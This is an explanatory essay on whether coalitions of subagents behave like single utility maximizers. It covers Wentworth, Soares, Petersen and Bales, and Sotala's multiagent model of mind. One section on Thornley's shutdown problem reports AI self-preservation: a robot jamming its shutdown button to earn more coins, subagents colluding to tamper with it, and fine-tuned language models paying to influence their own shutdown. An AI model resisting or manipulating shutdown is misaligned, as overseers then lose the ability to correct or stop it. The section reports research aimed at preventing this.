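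Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Wentworth about this and wrote up the exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In his example, Alice mostly wants peppers, Bob mostly wants mushrooms, and a mushroom costs three peppers. The example is meant to show that a market in which Alice is rich accepts a large trade that a market in which Bob is rich refuses. But Soares mistakenly inverts a derivative when he calculates what each would hold at that price. With the right figures, Alice has six peppers for every mushroom and Bob has 1.5, and both markets refuse the offer of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms because it is below the going rate. An offer of 60,000 peppers would produce the contrast he wanted, if the rich trader has 20,000 mushrooms.

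Soares accepts the general point but thinks Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. He sees no reason why a market should have preferences over total quantities of peppers and mushrooms. It could have preferences over who gets what. A trade that enriches Alice would then be a different outcome from one that enriches Bob, and the wealth distribution would no longer be hidden.

In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that the market still isn't a single agent. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, even though the two together would leave Alice two peppers better off and Bob no worse off. Even when everyone's holdings are known, the market leaves some allocations unranked, just as the committee leaves pepperoni and mushroom unranked. In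 2019 Wentworth saw nothing wrong with such refusals, but he retracted that view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

### When a market does act like one agent

Economists have known since the 1950s when total demand depends only on prices and total wealth, whoever holds it. As Wolitzky, in *Applications of Consumer Theory*, a set of MIT lecture slides, states the condition, the highest utility that consumer i can reach with wealth wᵢ at prices p must have the form

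vᵢ(p, wᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × wᵢ

The term aᵢ can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone, so that an extra dollar changes total purchases in the same way no matter who receives it. The two traders don't meet this condition. Trader 1 would spend 80 cents of an extra dollar on X and trader 2 only 20 cents, so moving $25 from trader 2 to trader 1 raises total spending on X by $15, which is the jump from 50% to 65%.

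Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives two typical sets of assumptions that guarantee a representative agent. Both require *homothetic* preferences, meaning that someone whose wealth doubles buys twice as much of everything. One set also requires everyone to have identical preferences, while the other requires everyone's share of total income to stay fixed. Kirman thinks few economists would find these assumptions plausible.

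The traders' preferences are homothetic, so the market does have a representative agent for as long as their wealth shares stay fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, build on this older result. They show how to compute a single consumer who matches any population with homothetic preferences, provided that the consumer's tastes may depend on how income is distributed. For the two traders, this consumer has the utility function

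(0.2 + 0.6w) ln X + (0.8 − 0.6w) ln Y

where X and Y are now the market's totals. At any given moment, then, this market does behave like a utility maximizer, but one whose goals drift as wealth changes hands. An observer who watched it only briefly might see nothing to suggest more than one agent.

The drift depends on the traders not insuring each other. In *complete markets*, people can trade in advance on every possible event, including each possible movement in the price of X. According to *Lecture 0*, a set of Oxford economics slides, one can construct a representative agent under complete markets, although the distribution of wealth can still influence its choices. The slides also describe complete markets as unrealistic.

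Without homothetic preferences, a market can fail to act like one agent even if nobody's wealth ever changes. Wolitzky's example has two shoppers with $4 each, one who prefers apples and one who prefers bananas, and neither has much use for more than two of the same fruit. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, the apple lover buys two apples and one banana, while the banana lover buys two bananas. Together they buy two apples and three bananas. When the prices are reversed, they buy three apples and two bananas. In each case they spend $8, though the other basket would have cost $7. A single shopper who always wants more fruit can't prefer each basket to the other, so no fixed utility function over the totals explains both purchases. Wentworth's account of markets is incomplete because shifting wealth is only one way a market can fail to have a utility function.

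Even when a representative agent exists, its preferences may not match those of the group's members. Kirman describes a numerical example by the economist Michael Jerison with two people whose shares of income are fixed. A single maximizer reproduces their combined choices exactly, but it prefers the first of two situations while both people prefer the second. If a mind works like this, a utility function could predict all of a person's choices and still rank one outcome above another that every subagent prefers.

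Alignment writers sometimes look to Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018) for a broader result. The paper examines when a representative agent can have the same type of utility function as the people it represents. When each person has their own consumption, this is possible only if utility is linear in consumption and people's characteristics merely add a constant to it. That condition excludes nearly every utility function economists use, including the traders' logarithms. The result still allows a market to have a utility function of some other type, which is the possibility that matters for Wentworth.

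### From markets to minds

Wentworth argues that evolution and competition weed out systems that waste resources, but usually don't select against path dependence itself. Because human behaviour looks highly path-dependent, he proposes that people's choices approximate those of a committee of utility maximizers in most situations. If a future AI scanned a person's connectome, the full map of connections in the brain, and calculated the preferences embedded in it, he bets that it would find several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than one, though he suspects that neither picture is complete.

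The representation claim is weaker than this bet. It shows that if a person's choices among finitely many options contain no cycles, some committee would make the same choices. It doesn't show that the person contains a committee, just as the hospital administrator who never wastes a chance to save a life need not have a price in mind. A single agent that keeps what it has whenever it is unsure would also refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom. Even if there is a committee, we can't identify its members from its choices. The proof by sorting gives a pizza committee in which both members like both toppings and disagree only about which is better. This committee accepts the same swaps as the one in the table, where each member is indifferent to one of the toppings.

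We could distinguish these two committees by offering them gambles. Suppose an agent with a pepperoni pizza can trade it for a 90% chance of a pizza with both toppings and a 10% chance of plain cheese. The pepperoni member in the table has a utility of 1 now and would expect 0.9 from the gamble, so that committee refuses. If we treat positions in the sorted lines as utilities, the other committee's members have utilities of 1 and 2 now, and both would expect 2.7, so they accept.

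*Why Subagents?* leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth conjectures that a committee of maximizers, each with its own probabilities, can represent any unexploitable system under uncertainty, and he calls this a wide-open problem. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had already solved part of it in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They study lotteries with known odds and keep the standard axioms except completeness. They show that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another only if no function in the set gives the preferred lottery a lower expected value. This is Wentworth's veto committee applied to lotteries. But its members share the same probabilities, whereas parts of a mind might disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. The result also assumes its axioms, so it doesn't establish that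 unexploitable systems must satisfy them.

Wentworth's model also assumes that a system in the same state will always give the same answer to the same offer, but people often don't. If someone accepts mushroom for pepperoni on three evenings out of five, we can keep the model only by supposing that some hidden state differs between the evenings. With enough hidden state, though, almost any behaviour is consistent. If we count a professorship after three swaps as a different state from a professorship before any, even the academic who paid the dean $60 for nothing has not necessarily returned to the same state. AI Impacts made the same point about utility functions. The committee model is testable only if we decide in advance which internal variables count.

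The veto rule fits some human behaviour, such as a reluctance to give up something valuable for something of a different kind. It fits the man with the alarm clock less well. If one part of him wants to run, another wants to sleep, and each has a veto, then either the sleeper should block the alarm in the evening or the runner should stop him from turning it off. He should keep to whatever was already arranged, but he sets the alarm and then turns it off. Minsky's child would also get stuck under this rule. Wrecker would veto a seventh block, Builder would veto knocking the tower down, and the tower would stay at six blocks permanently. In Minsky's account, the deadlock instead weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent in charge of them both, until one of its rivals takes over.

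A reader of *Why Subagents?* raised a related doubt, asking whether a majority of subagents, rather than all of them, might decide things like what enters awareness. Another reader replied that the subagents needn't literally be unanimous. In a given situation, some may be strong enough to block a decision, and if we ignore those that are weak or uninterested, the rest look like a committee whose members each have a veto. This is more realistic, but the outcome then depends on which subagents are strong at the time, and the committee model has no measure of strength.

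In the market model, a subagent's influence can change with its wealth. If the subagent that wants to sleep grew richer overnight and the one that wants to run grew richer by day, the man's reversals would be easy to explain. But Wentworth doesn't identify anything in a brain that subagents could earn, spend and lose. Without an independent way to measure wealth, we would be inferring that the first subagent was richer from the fact that the man stayed in bed.

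## Does a coalition turn into a single maximizer?

In Nate Soares's dialogue with Wentworth, Alice and Bob each veto one of two trades and so miss a joint gain of two peppers. Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. He argued that agents that can find such deals combine into a larger agent.

Alice and Bob can make such deals even if they can't pass goods to each other. Suppose they know that someone will offer the market one of two trades, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose $1 will veto the trade. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

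A system can therefore be immune to money pumps and still pass up sure gains. A proof that it has a utility function must assume that it avoids both faults. Soares conceded that he had sometimes failed to distinguish clearly between them.

Wentworth objected that the traders' utility functions don't determine how they should share the gains. Doubling all of Alice's utilities changes none of her choices, but it can change which trades maximize the sum of her utility and Bob's. Soares agreed that the group needs further information, such as what each member considers fair. So even if a coalition becomes a single maximizer, we can't work out from its members' utilities alone what it will maximize.

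Wentworth also said that none of this would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on better terms. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but his claim was about agents smart enough to notice the gains and able to coordinate. Wentworth still bet that most people are more like the market than like Soares's ideal agent.

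### A contract over pizza

Wentworth changed his mind about incomplete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell. They cast themselves as two subagents who have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Subagent | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one, as in Wentworth's veto committee. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

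Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the system prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function can represent these preferences, even if we treat a missing preference as a tie, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, making those two equal even though the system prefers pepperoni.

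The preferences in Wentworth's 2019 pizza example were not strongly incomplete, because the only unranked pair was pepperoni and mushroom. We could give those two the same utility, as long as we allow a maximizer to refuse free swaps between equals. But if we add cash, and an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between mushroom and pepperoni, then mushroom with $9, mushroom with $10 and pepperoni with $10 fit the definition. So do Thornley's egg, the same egg with a dollar added, and the wedding album.

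When preferences are not strongly incomplete, we can build a utility function by sorting the options into tiers. Suppose X and Y are unranked, and so are Y and Z. Then X and Z must be unranked too, or the preferences would be strongly incomplete, so all three can go in the same tier. Similar reasoning shows that if one option in a tier beats an option in another tier, every option in the first tier beats every option in the second. We can then number the tiers from worst to best and use each tier's number as the utility of its options.

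### Working out the contract

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will then get one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes in place, they keep whatever they start with, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

Before they know which pizza they will get, they sign a contract. John agrees not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They now get anchovy or pepperoni, each with probability 1/2. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The group also now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

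This contract doesn't always benefit both of them. Suppose they start with mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. Without a contract, David's expected utility is 2.5 and John's is 1.25. If both waive their vetoes, they end up with anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni the rest. John's expected utility doubles to 2.5, but David's falls to 2.25 because he gives up anchovy more often than he gains it.

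Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. John always waives his veto, and a random draw when they sign gives a 1/3 chance that David waives his. The chance of ending with anchovy is then 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3) = 3/4, the same as before the contract. The remaining 1/4 chance now goes to pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both gain. David expects 2.75 and John 1.5.

Whichever way the draw goes, a utility function now fits the group's preferences. If David waives, the group has the complete ranking above. If he doesn't, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked relative to each other, but both rank above mushroom and below sausage, so the function can assign them the same value.

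The same trick works for any strongly incomplete preferences, as long as the relevant offers have some chance of coming up. Raising the first waiver's probability makes C more likely and raising the second's makes C less likely, so some combination of the two moves probability from A to B without changing the chance of C. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since a system that has them can do better by its own standards by committing to a more complete ranking.

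However, the contract only produces a ranking of pizzas. An expected-utility maximizer must also rank gambles in a way that satisfies independence and continuity, which the contract doesn't guarantee. Harsanyi's theorem, which Richard Ngo discusses in connection with coalitional agency, assumes the group already meets those conditions.

### What could prevent a deal

Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have a rigorous proof, and they list several weak points. One is that John and David must agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose David thinks they will start with anchovy 90% of the time, while John thinks the chance is 50%. If John always waives his veto, David would gain 2 in the 10% of cases where they start with mushroom and lose 1 whenever he waives in the other 90%, so he would agree to waive in at most 22% of those anchovy cases. John would lose 1 in half the cases and could gain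 2 in the other half, so he would insist that David waive in more than 50% of the anchovy cases. If John waives less often, both limits shrink in proportion, so no contract of this kind suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree about probabilities could still make bets or buy insurance from each other, which might make a deal possible again.

The contract must also be enforceable. Once the group has anchovy, David would do better to break his promise and keep a pizza worth 3 to him instead of one worth 2. Companies have courts to prevent this, but a mind needs another way to enforce agreements between its parts. In the man with the alarm clock, the part that wants to run might concede a lie-in on Sunday in return for an early start on Monday. By Monday, the part that wants to sleep has already had its lie-in and no longer has a reason to get up.

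Bargaining can also break down. With the 1/4 and 3/4 starting odds, both John and David gain if David waives with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants a probability close to 1/6 and John wants one close to 2/3, and if they can't agree, neither gains. Nothing in their utilities makes 1/3 the fair choice, since it is only the value that keeps the amount of anchovy constant.

The argument also assumes that the subagents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. In the model, they never accept a worse pizza in order to swap it for a better one later. If many vegetarians would trade sausage for mushroom, John and David should value mushroom because they can trade it for sausage. But that value falls as time runs out or as they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought, so they would have to agree on a policy for changing circumstances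 instead of a fixed ranking. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the combination of short-sighted trading and far-sighted contracting does occur. A designer, evolution or a neural network's training process could adjust a system's preferences in advance, even if the system itself never looks ahead.

The contract argument has an awkward consequence for economists who deny that real markets have representative agents. If traders really are missing out on gains, anyone who arranges the necessary contracts could take a cut, so these economists need to explain why they haven't become rich by doing so. One possible explanation is that contracts cost money to write and enforce. The economists and the contract argument could then both be right, with markets failing to act like one agent because the remaining gains are too small to cover that cost.

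### Thornley and Petersen on the missed gains

Thornley argues that no coherence theorem forces an agent to have complete preferences. This doesn't refute the contract argument, because Wentworth and Lorell rely on an incentive to complete preferences, not on a coherence theorem. Thornley had also noticed the fault in Wentworth's committee. An agent that trades only when it prefers the new option will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, even if it knows that it could then swap anchovy for pepperoni. It ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers. Thornley blames this on the agent's trading rule, and thinks an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a better one.

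In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proves that a suitable rule exists. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, the standard Soares had demanded. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent compares whole plans. It discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, or that was worse than an acceptable plan at an earlier point, and can then choose freely among the rest. Petersen shows that agents following this rule are invulnerable even when they are uncertain what will happen, and that the rule never requires them to act against a preference.

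Suppose a single agent faces John and David's first problem, with equal chances of mushroom and anchovy, and prefers one plan to another only if the plan scores higher on both of their scales. It has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Result | David's scale | John's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
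| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy for certain | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The agent discards the first plan because the second is better on both scales. It can choose any of the other three, since none of them is better than another on both scales. It avoids the committee's mistake without signing a contract or ranking anchovy against pepperoni. This is a counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's general conclusion that an agent must maximize a utility function to avoid choosing plans it considers worse. But a committee whose members look only one trade ahead and keep their vetoes can still gain from a contract.

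In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth replied that the agent still completes its preferences, but does so all at once when it chooses a plan. In the table's example, a maximizer that gives John's and David's utilities equal weight would accept both offers. One that gives David 80% of the weight would accept only anchovy, and one that gives John 80% would accept only pepperoni. An observer could therefore describe the agent as a maximizer with a particular pair of weights, whichever plan it follows.

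Petersen answers that the agent's choice doesn't reveal a preference. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water, with hay five metres away in one direction and water five metres away in another. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might walk to the water next time. The mule isn't indifferent either, since a slightly bigger bale of hay might not settle its choice.

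He also considers whether repeated choices could gradually force an agent into complete preferences, which he calls *trammelling*. He argues that this won't happen if the agent can foresee the choices it might face, because it settles on a plan for all of them at the start. Surprises can cause some trammelling. Suppose Thornley's agent gives up the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it the egg less a dollar. It must refuse, as it would under Thornley's policy, even though it doesn't rank the reduced egg below the album. Petersen proves that such effects are limited if the options divide into classes so that the agent ranks two options exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. Eggs and albums with different amounts of cash might divide this way, but John and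 David's pizzas don't, since both of them rank sausage above everything else.

In the same discussion, Petersen distinguishes an agent whose own preferences are incomplete from a group of subagents whose disagreements leave options unranked. He thinks collusion between subagents is the main initial obstacle to creating incomplete preferences in the second way. Wentworth doubts that the distinction matters, because he expects an agent to commit itself to any course of action its subagents would have agreed on. Petersen asks for an example in which the agent itself, rather than the negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer such a commitment to following his rule. His theorem suggests that no such example exists, at least among the sure gains it covers.

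### How strong is the pressure?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales considers whether advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers because they need to avoid money pumps. He is less sympathetic to incomplete preferences than Thornley, and suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. He still rejects the larger argument, for two other reasons.

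His first objection concerns continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance, a 0.01% chance or any smaller chance. The agent doesn't suffer a sure loss, because the penny reduces a risk it cares about. A coalition could therefore complete its ranking of pizzas, never fall for a money pump and still not maximize expected utility.

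Bales also doubts that becoming immune to exploitation is worth the effort. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses money only if it meets someone who knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect it from fraud or threats. The effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world also takes too much computation to be practical.

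His example of company boards applies to coalitions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that decides by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle, which makes it open to a money pump. Many boards still vote this way despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because the problem usually does them little harm or because voting has other advantages. A coalition might leave its preferences incomplete for the same reasons. In the randomized pizza contract, John and David each gain only 0.25, so they wouldn't sign it if the burden of negotiating outweighed that gain for either of them.

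This undermines the prediction that every capable coalition will become a single maximizer, but not the claim that there is some pressure in that direction. Bales himself thinks it plausible that such pressure will bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. An AI's parts might also be able to make contracts much more easily than the members of a company board, if they can inspect each other or if a designer can write an agreement into the AI's code.

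### Preferences that permit shutdown

The dispute matters for alignment because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people turn them off. His entry in an alignment contest prompted Wentworth and Lorell to develop Soares's objection. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley aims for an agent that shuts down when people want it to and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is hard to remove every means a capable agent has of resisting shutdown, so he looks for preferences that would give it no motive to resist.

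Ordinary preferences tend to give an agent a reason to influence whether it is shut down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley proves that, under several assumptions about how an agent ranks and plans its options, the agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when nobody presses it. If it prefers what follows when someone does, it will try to bring about its own shutdown.

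In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent prefers earning six coins in two hours to earning five in two hours, but has no preference between either and earning three coins in one hour. Thornley proves that these strongly incomplete preferences, with some further conditions, lead to a property he calls *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

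Suppose a robot has an even chance of running for one hour or two, and would earn three coins in a one-hour run or six in a two-hour run. For one coin it can jam the button, which raises the chance of a two-hour run to 90%. A robot that maximizes expected coins jams the button, because doing so earns (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 5) = 4.7 coins on average, compared with 4.5 for leaving it alone. A robot with Neutrality+ compares the payoffs separately for each run length. Jamming the button would leave it with two coins instead of three after a short run and five instead of six after a long one, so it leaves the button alone.

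Wentworth and Lorell thought their argument threatened this plan. In his exchange with Petersen, Wentworth pictured the robot as two subagents, one that wants someone to press the button and one that doesn't. They could agree to cause a press when it would especially benefit the first and prevent one when that would especially benefit the second, so the robot would tamper with the button after all. He also worried that an agent following Petersen's rule might start by choosing a plan that includes or excludes a press, then resist anyone who tried to change that outcome. Petersen agreed that his rule alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to prevent this kind of interference.

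The threat from a deal depends on what the subagents want. Wentworth's two subagents would each give something up to make their favoured outcome more likely. A subagent that cared only about how many coins the robot earns if it runs for exactly one hour would have no reason to make a one-hour run more likely. It might trade coins with a similar subagent for two-hour runs, but neither would give anything up to change the time of shutdown. Neutrality+ also allows the robot to maximize something, so the danger of becoming a single maximizer depends on whether the quantity it maximizes gives it a reason to influence the button.

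Training an agent to have such preferences is a separate problem. Wentworth's committee doesn't swap options it hasn't ranked, whereas Thornley wants agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents to move around a grid, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length. The agents learned to vary the length while pursuing their goals effectively at each length.

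Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. They report that the average probability of paying roughly halved. Qwen's fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

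The models' new behavior therefore partly carried over to a situation they hadn't trained on, though Qwen still had a 30% chance of paying to influence its shutdown. A harder test of the contract argument would be an agent that can commit itself in advance or rewrite its own preferences, and that would gain by doing so.

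## Kaj Sotala's multiagent model of human psychology

Wentworth's models don't include a way to measure how strong each subagent in a brain is. Kaj Sotala, an emotion coach who has also researched the long-term consequences of advanced AI, measures a subagent's strength by its power to put things into consciousness. In *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019), he argues that the usual picture of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that works until some hidden detail starts to matter.

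In a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How many minds do you have?*, Sotala gives the example of a couple who keep having the same stupid argument. One of them decides to stay out of it next time, but gets drawn in again. We could also describe this person as a single agent whose goals change with the situation, and Sotala doesn't draw a sharp line between that description and his multiagent one. He finds the multiagent description more useful when someone knows beforehand what they want to do and then does something else.

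### The global workspace

The model builds on *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness from cognitive neuroscience. In this theory, many specialized brain systems work at the same time, mostly outside awareness, and compete to put information into a shared workspace. On the standard interpretation, the workspace holds only one item at a time and sends it to all the other systems. The theory is about *conscious access*, the sense in which a person is conscious of something if they can report it to others.

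Suppose someone is absorbed in a task when there is a sudden noise. A system that has been monitoring sounds treats the noise as important and pushes it into the workspace, where it displaces the task. Other systems can now respond to the noise. For example, one that detects threats might make the person anxious.

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from masking experiments. A researcher flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covers it with a pattern. People say they saw no word, but it can still speed up their response to the same word a moment later. When the researcher leaves out the pattern, people can report the word, and brain activity spreads well beyond the visual areas. The interview's host also mentions people with brain damage who report seeing nothing but can still catch a ball, though he says he hasn't checked the details of those studies.

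These findings suggest that the brain does a lot without awareness, and that conscious information reaches more of the brain than unconscious information does. They don't show that the competing systems have goals. A system that only detects sounds can also compete for the workspace, and we can predict what it will do without attributing desires to it.

### From boredom to the phone

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala (2019) gives explicit rules for how subagents compete. At each time step, subagents submit mental objects, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast, to the workspace. Subagents that submit the same object are voting for it. One object then enters the workspace at random, with probability proportional to its votes. If an intention stays there for several steps, the person acts on it.

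An example from Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) illustrates these rules. Someone checks social media whenever they are bored. When boredom enters the workspace, a habit strengthened by past rewards responds with an intention to look at the phone. A planning subagent, which has registered that idle moments used to produce good ideas, submits an intention to let the mind wander.

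Sotala doesn't give numbers, but suppose the habit has eight votes and the planner two, and an intention must last for three steps. The intention to look at the phone will then win about 97% of the time, or about 73% if the votes are six to four. The three-step requirement therefore makes the habit's share of wins larger than its share of votes. Afterwards, a self-narrative subagent records that "I" looked at the phone. It has access to the intention and the action but not to the votes, so it may describe a contested decision as the choice of a single person.

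To change the habit, the person first practises noticing the intention when it appears. That observation enters the workspace and prompts the planner to vote for something else, such as smiling and focusing on pleasant sensations in the body. If this feels better than looking at the phone, the new response gains votes each time, until it can win without the planner's help.

Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, to explain how intentions lead to movement. Different systems send the basal ganglia bids for and against each action, and a strong bid inhibits the systems making competing bids until one action dominates. His example is a diner at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. The hunger system's bids inhibit the threat system until two velociraptors come through the window. The threat system then bids strongly enough to suppress eating,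 and the diner runs.

If the strongest bid always suppresses the others, someone whose habit has six votes out of ten will look at the phone every time, rather than 73% of the time as in the workspace lottery. Sotala presents both accounts as simplifications, but anyone predicting how often a person gives in to a habit would have to choose between them.

### A robot that learns to avoid catastrophes

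In Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy Richard Schwartz developed, each part of the mind has its own feelings and aims. Sotala twice looked it up and dismissed it as nonsense. He took it seriously only after another technique for resolving inner conflicts led him to experiences that IFS seemed to describe. To persuade readers who share his first reaction, he tries to show that an engineer could arrive at something similar while building a robot.

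The robot learns by trial and error, which is dangerous if one of its errors could destroy it. It might also narrowly escape a disaster, forget it and do the same thing again. Sotala borrows a remedy that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016. The robot keeps a permanent record of "danger states", situations that have led to catastrophe, and uses them to train a *fear model*, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end badly. After burning its finger on one stove, the robot should be careful around other stoves, but it shouldn't run away whenever it sees one.

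Lipton and colleagues assumed that the designers could label the catastrophes in advance. Sotala instead gives his robot pain and hunger sensors. When their signals pass a threshold, the robot stops what it is doing to escape, and stores a memory of the situation and what led up to it. It later replays this memory in the workspace to train the fear model. Sotala compares the result to the Little Albert experiment, in which a researcher made a frightening noise whenever a baby saw a rat, and the baby came to fear furry things in general.

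A fear model reacts only once there are signs of danger, which may be too late if the danger is an angry crowd of people who have lost their jobs to robots. So Sotala adds a *manager*, a subagent that learns which actions tend to set off the fear model and blocks them in advance. The fear model might learn to recognize the protesters' badges, while the manager learns to keep the robot away from their headquarters. He adapted the manager from a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues, in which a "blocker" learns to predict which actions a human overseer would forbid. He also adds a *firefighter*, which tries to get the robot out of trouble once the fear model is active.

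Internal Family Systems (IFS) also uses the names "manager" and "firefighter" for two of its three kinds of extreme parts. The third kind, an *exile*, holds the memory of a painful event that the person couldn't cope with at the time, such as a romantic rejection. A manager tries to keep the exile out of consciousness, perhaps by stopping the person from asking anyone out. If they do ask someone out and get turned down, the exile's pain surfaces, and a firefighter may get them to drink until they can't feel it. Managers and firefighters are both called *protectors*.

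In both the robot and the person, protectors learn to prevent fear, not necessarily danger. A manager may block even the thought of the stove, so the robot can't think clearly about it. A firefighter may make the robot look at pictures for hours because the pictures drive the fear out of the workspace. Managers are also hard to detect, because they can block an action by voting for anything else that comes up. In its self-narrative, the robot may explain this only as occasional forgetfulness.

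Sotala's account of where parts come from differs from Schwartz's. Schwartz says in an interview with Kseib (2021), *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, that people are born with parts and trauma forces these parts out of their naturally valuable states. Sotala's robot instead creates its exiles and protectors in response to catastrophes. Sotala also rejects the idea in IFS that exiles split off to save the rest of the mind from damage. He argues that a painful event is only information, and that the brain stores it separately to avoid forgetting it.

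The derivation shows that something like IFS could arise from ordinary learning mechanisms, but Sotala says it doesn't establish that IFS is correct. He already knew the therapy when he designed the robot, so their resemblance isn't independent evidence for either. He also concedes that standard reinforcement learning should eventually learn to avoid the situations that trigger fear without separate managers. He adds managers because trial and error could take a very long time.

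### Blending and the Self

Suppose a manager subagent tries to hide that a person is bad at something. When the subject comes up, defensive thoughts enter the workspace with nothing to show which subagent they came from, and the person takes them for their own considered view or even for plain fact. IFS calls this *blending*.

To *unblend*, the person might picture the part as a figure some distance away, or draw it. Sotala interprets this as the brain routing the part's responses through a visualization system, so that the person sees a talking fox, for example. The mental systems that normally deal with other people can then respond to the fox, and the person can listen to it as they would to a friend. Sotala's own parts feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire than characters, but he says the method works very well for him.

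IFS also claims that beneath the parts everyone has a Self, which is calm, curious and compassionate. Sotala was most sceptical of this claim, because a mind made of subagents doesn't seem to have room for a true self. He changed his mind when he considered how people are supposed to reach the Self, by unblending from one part after another until no more remain. He now thinks "being in Self" is a state in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. On this view, the mind is calm and curious by default when nothing has set off an alarm. This removes the need for a homunculus in charge of the parts, though nobody has measured how votes are distributed among the subagents of a person in this state.

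### Akrasia as disagreement

*Akrasia* means acting against one's own better judgement. Sotala contrasts it with cases where people change their behaviour easily. For example, if someone points out that he could finish his chores faster in a different order, he will probably say "oh" and switch. He argues that when people know of an apparently better option and still don't take it, some of their subagents think the change is a good idea and others remain unconvinced.

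A person may fail to change because a protector is blocking the change. Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each new protector solves a problem that the earlier ones left, though Eric would probably call the result a failure of will.

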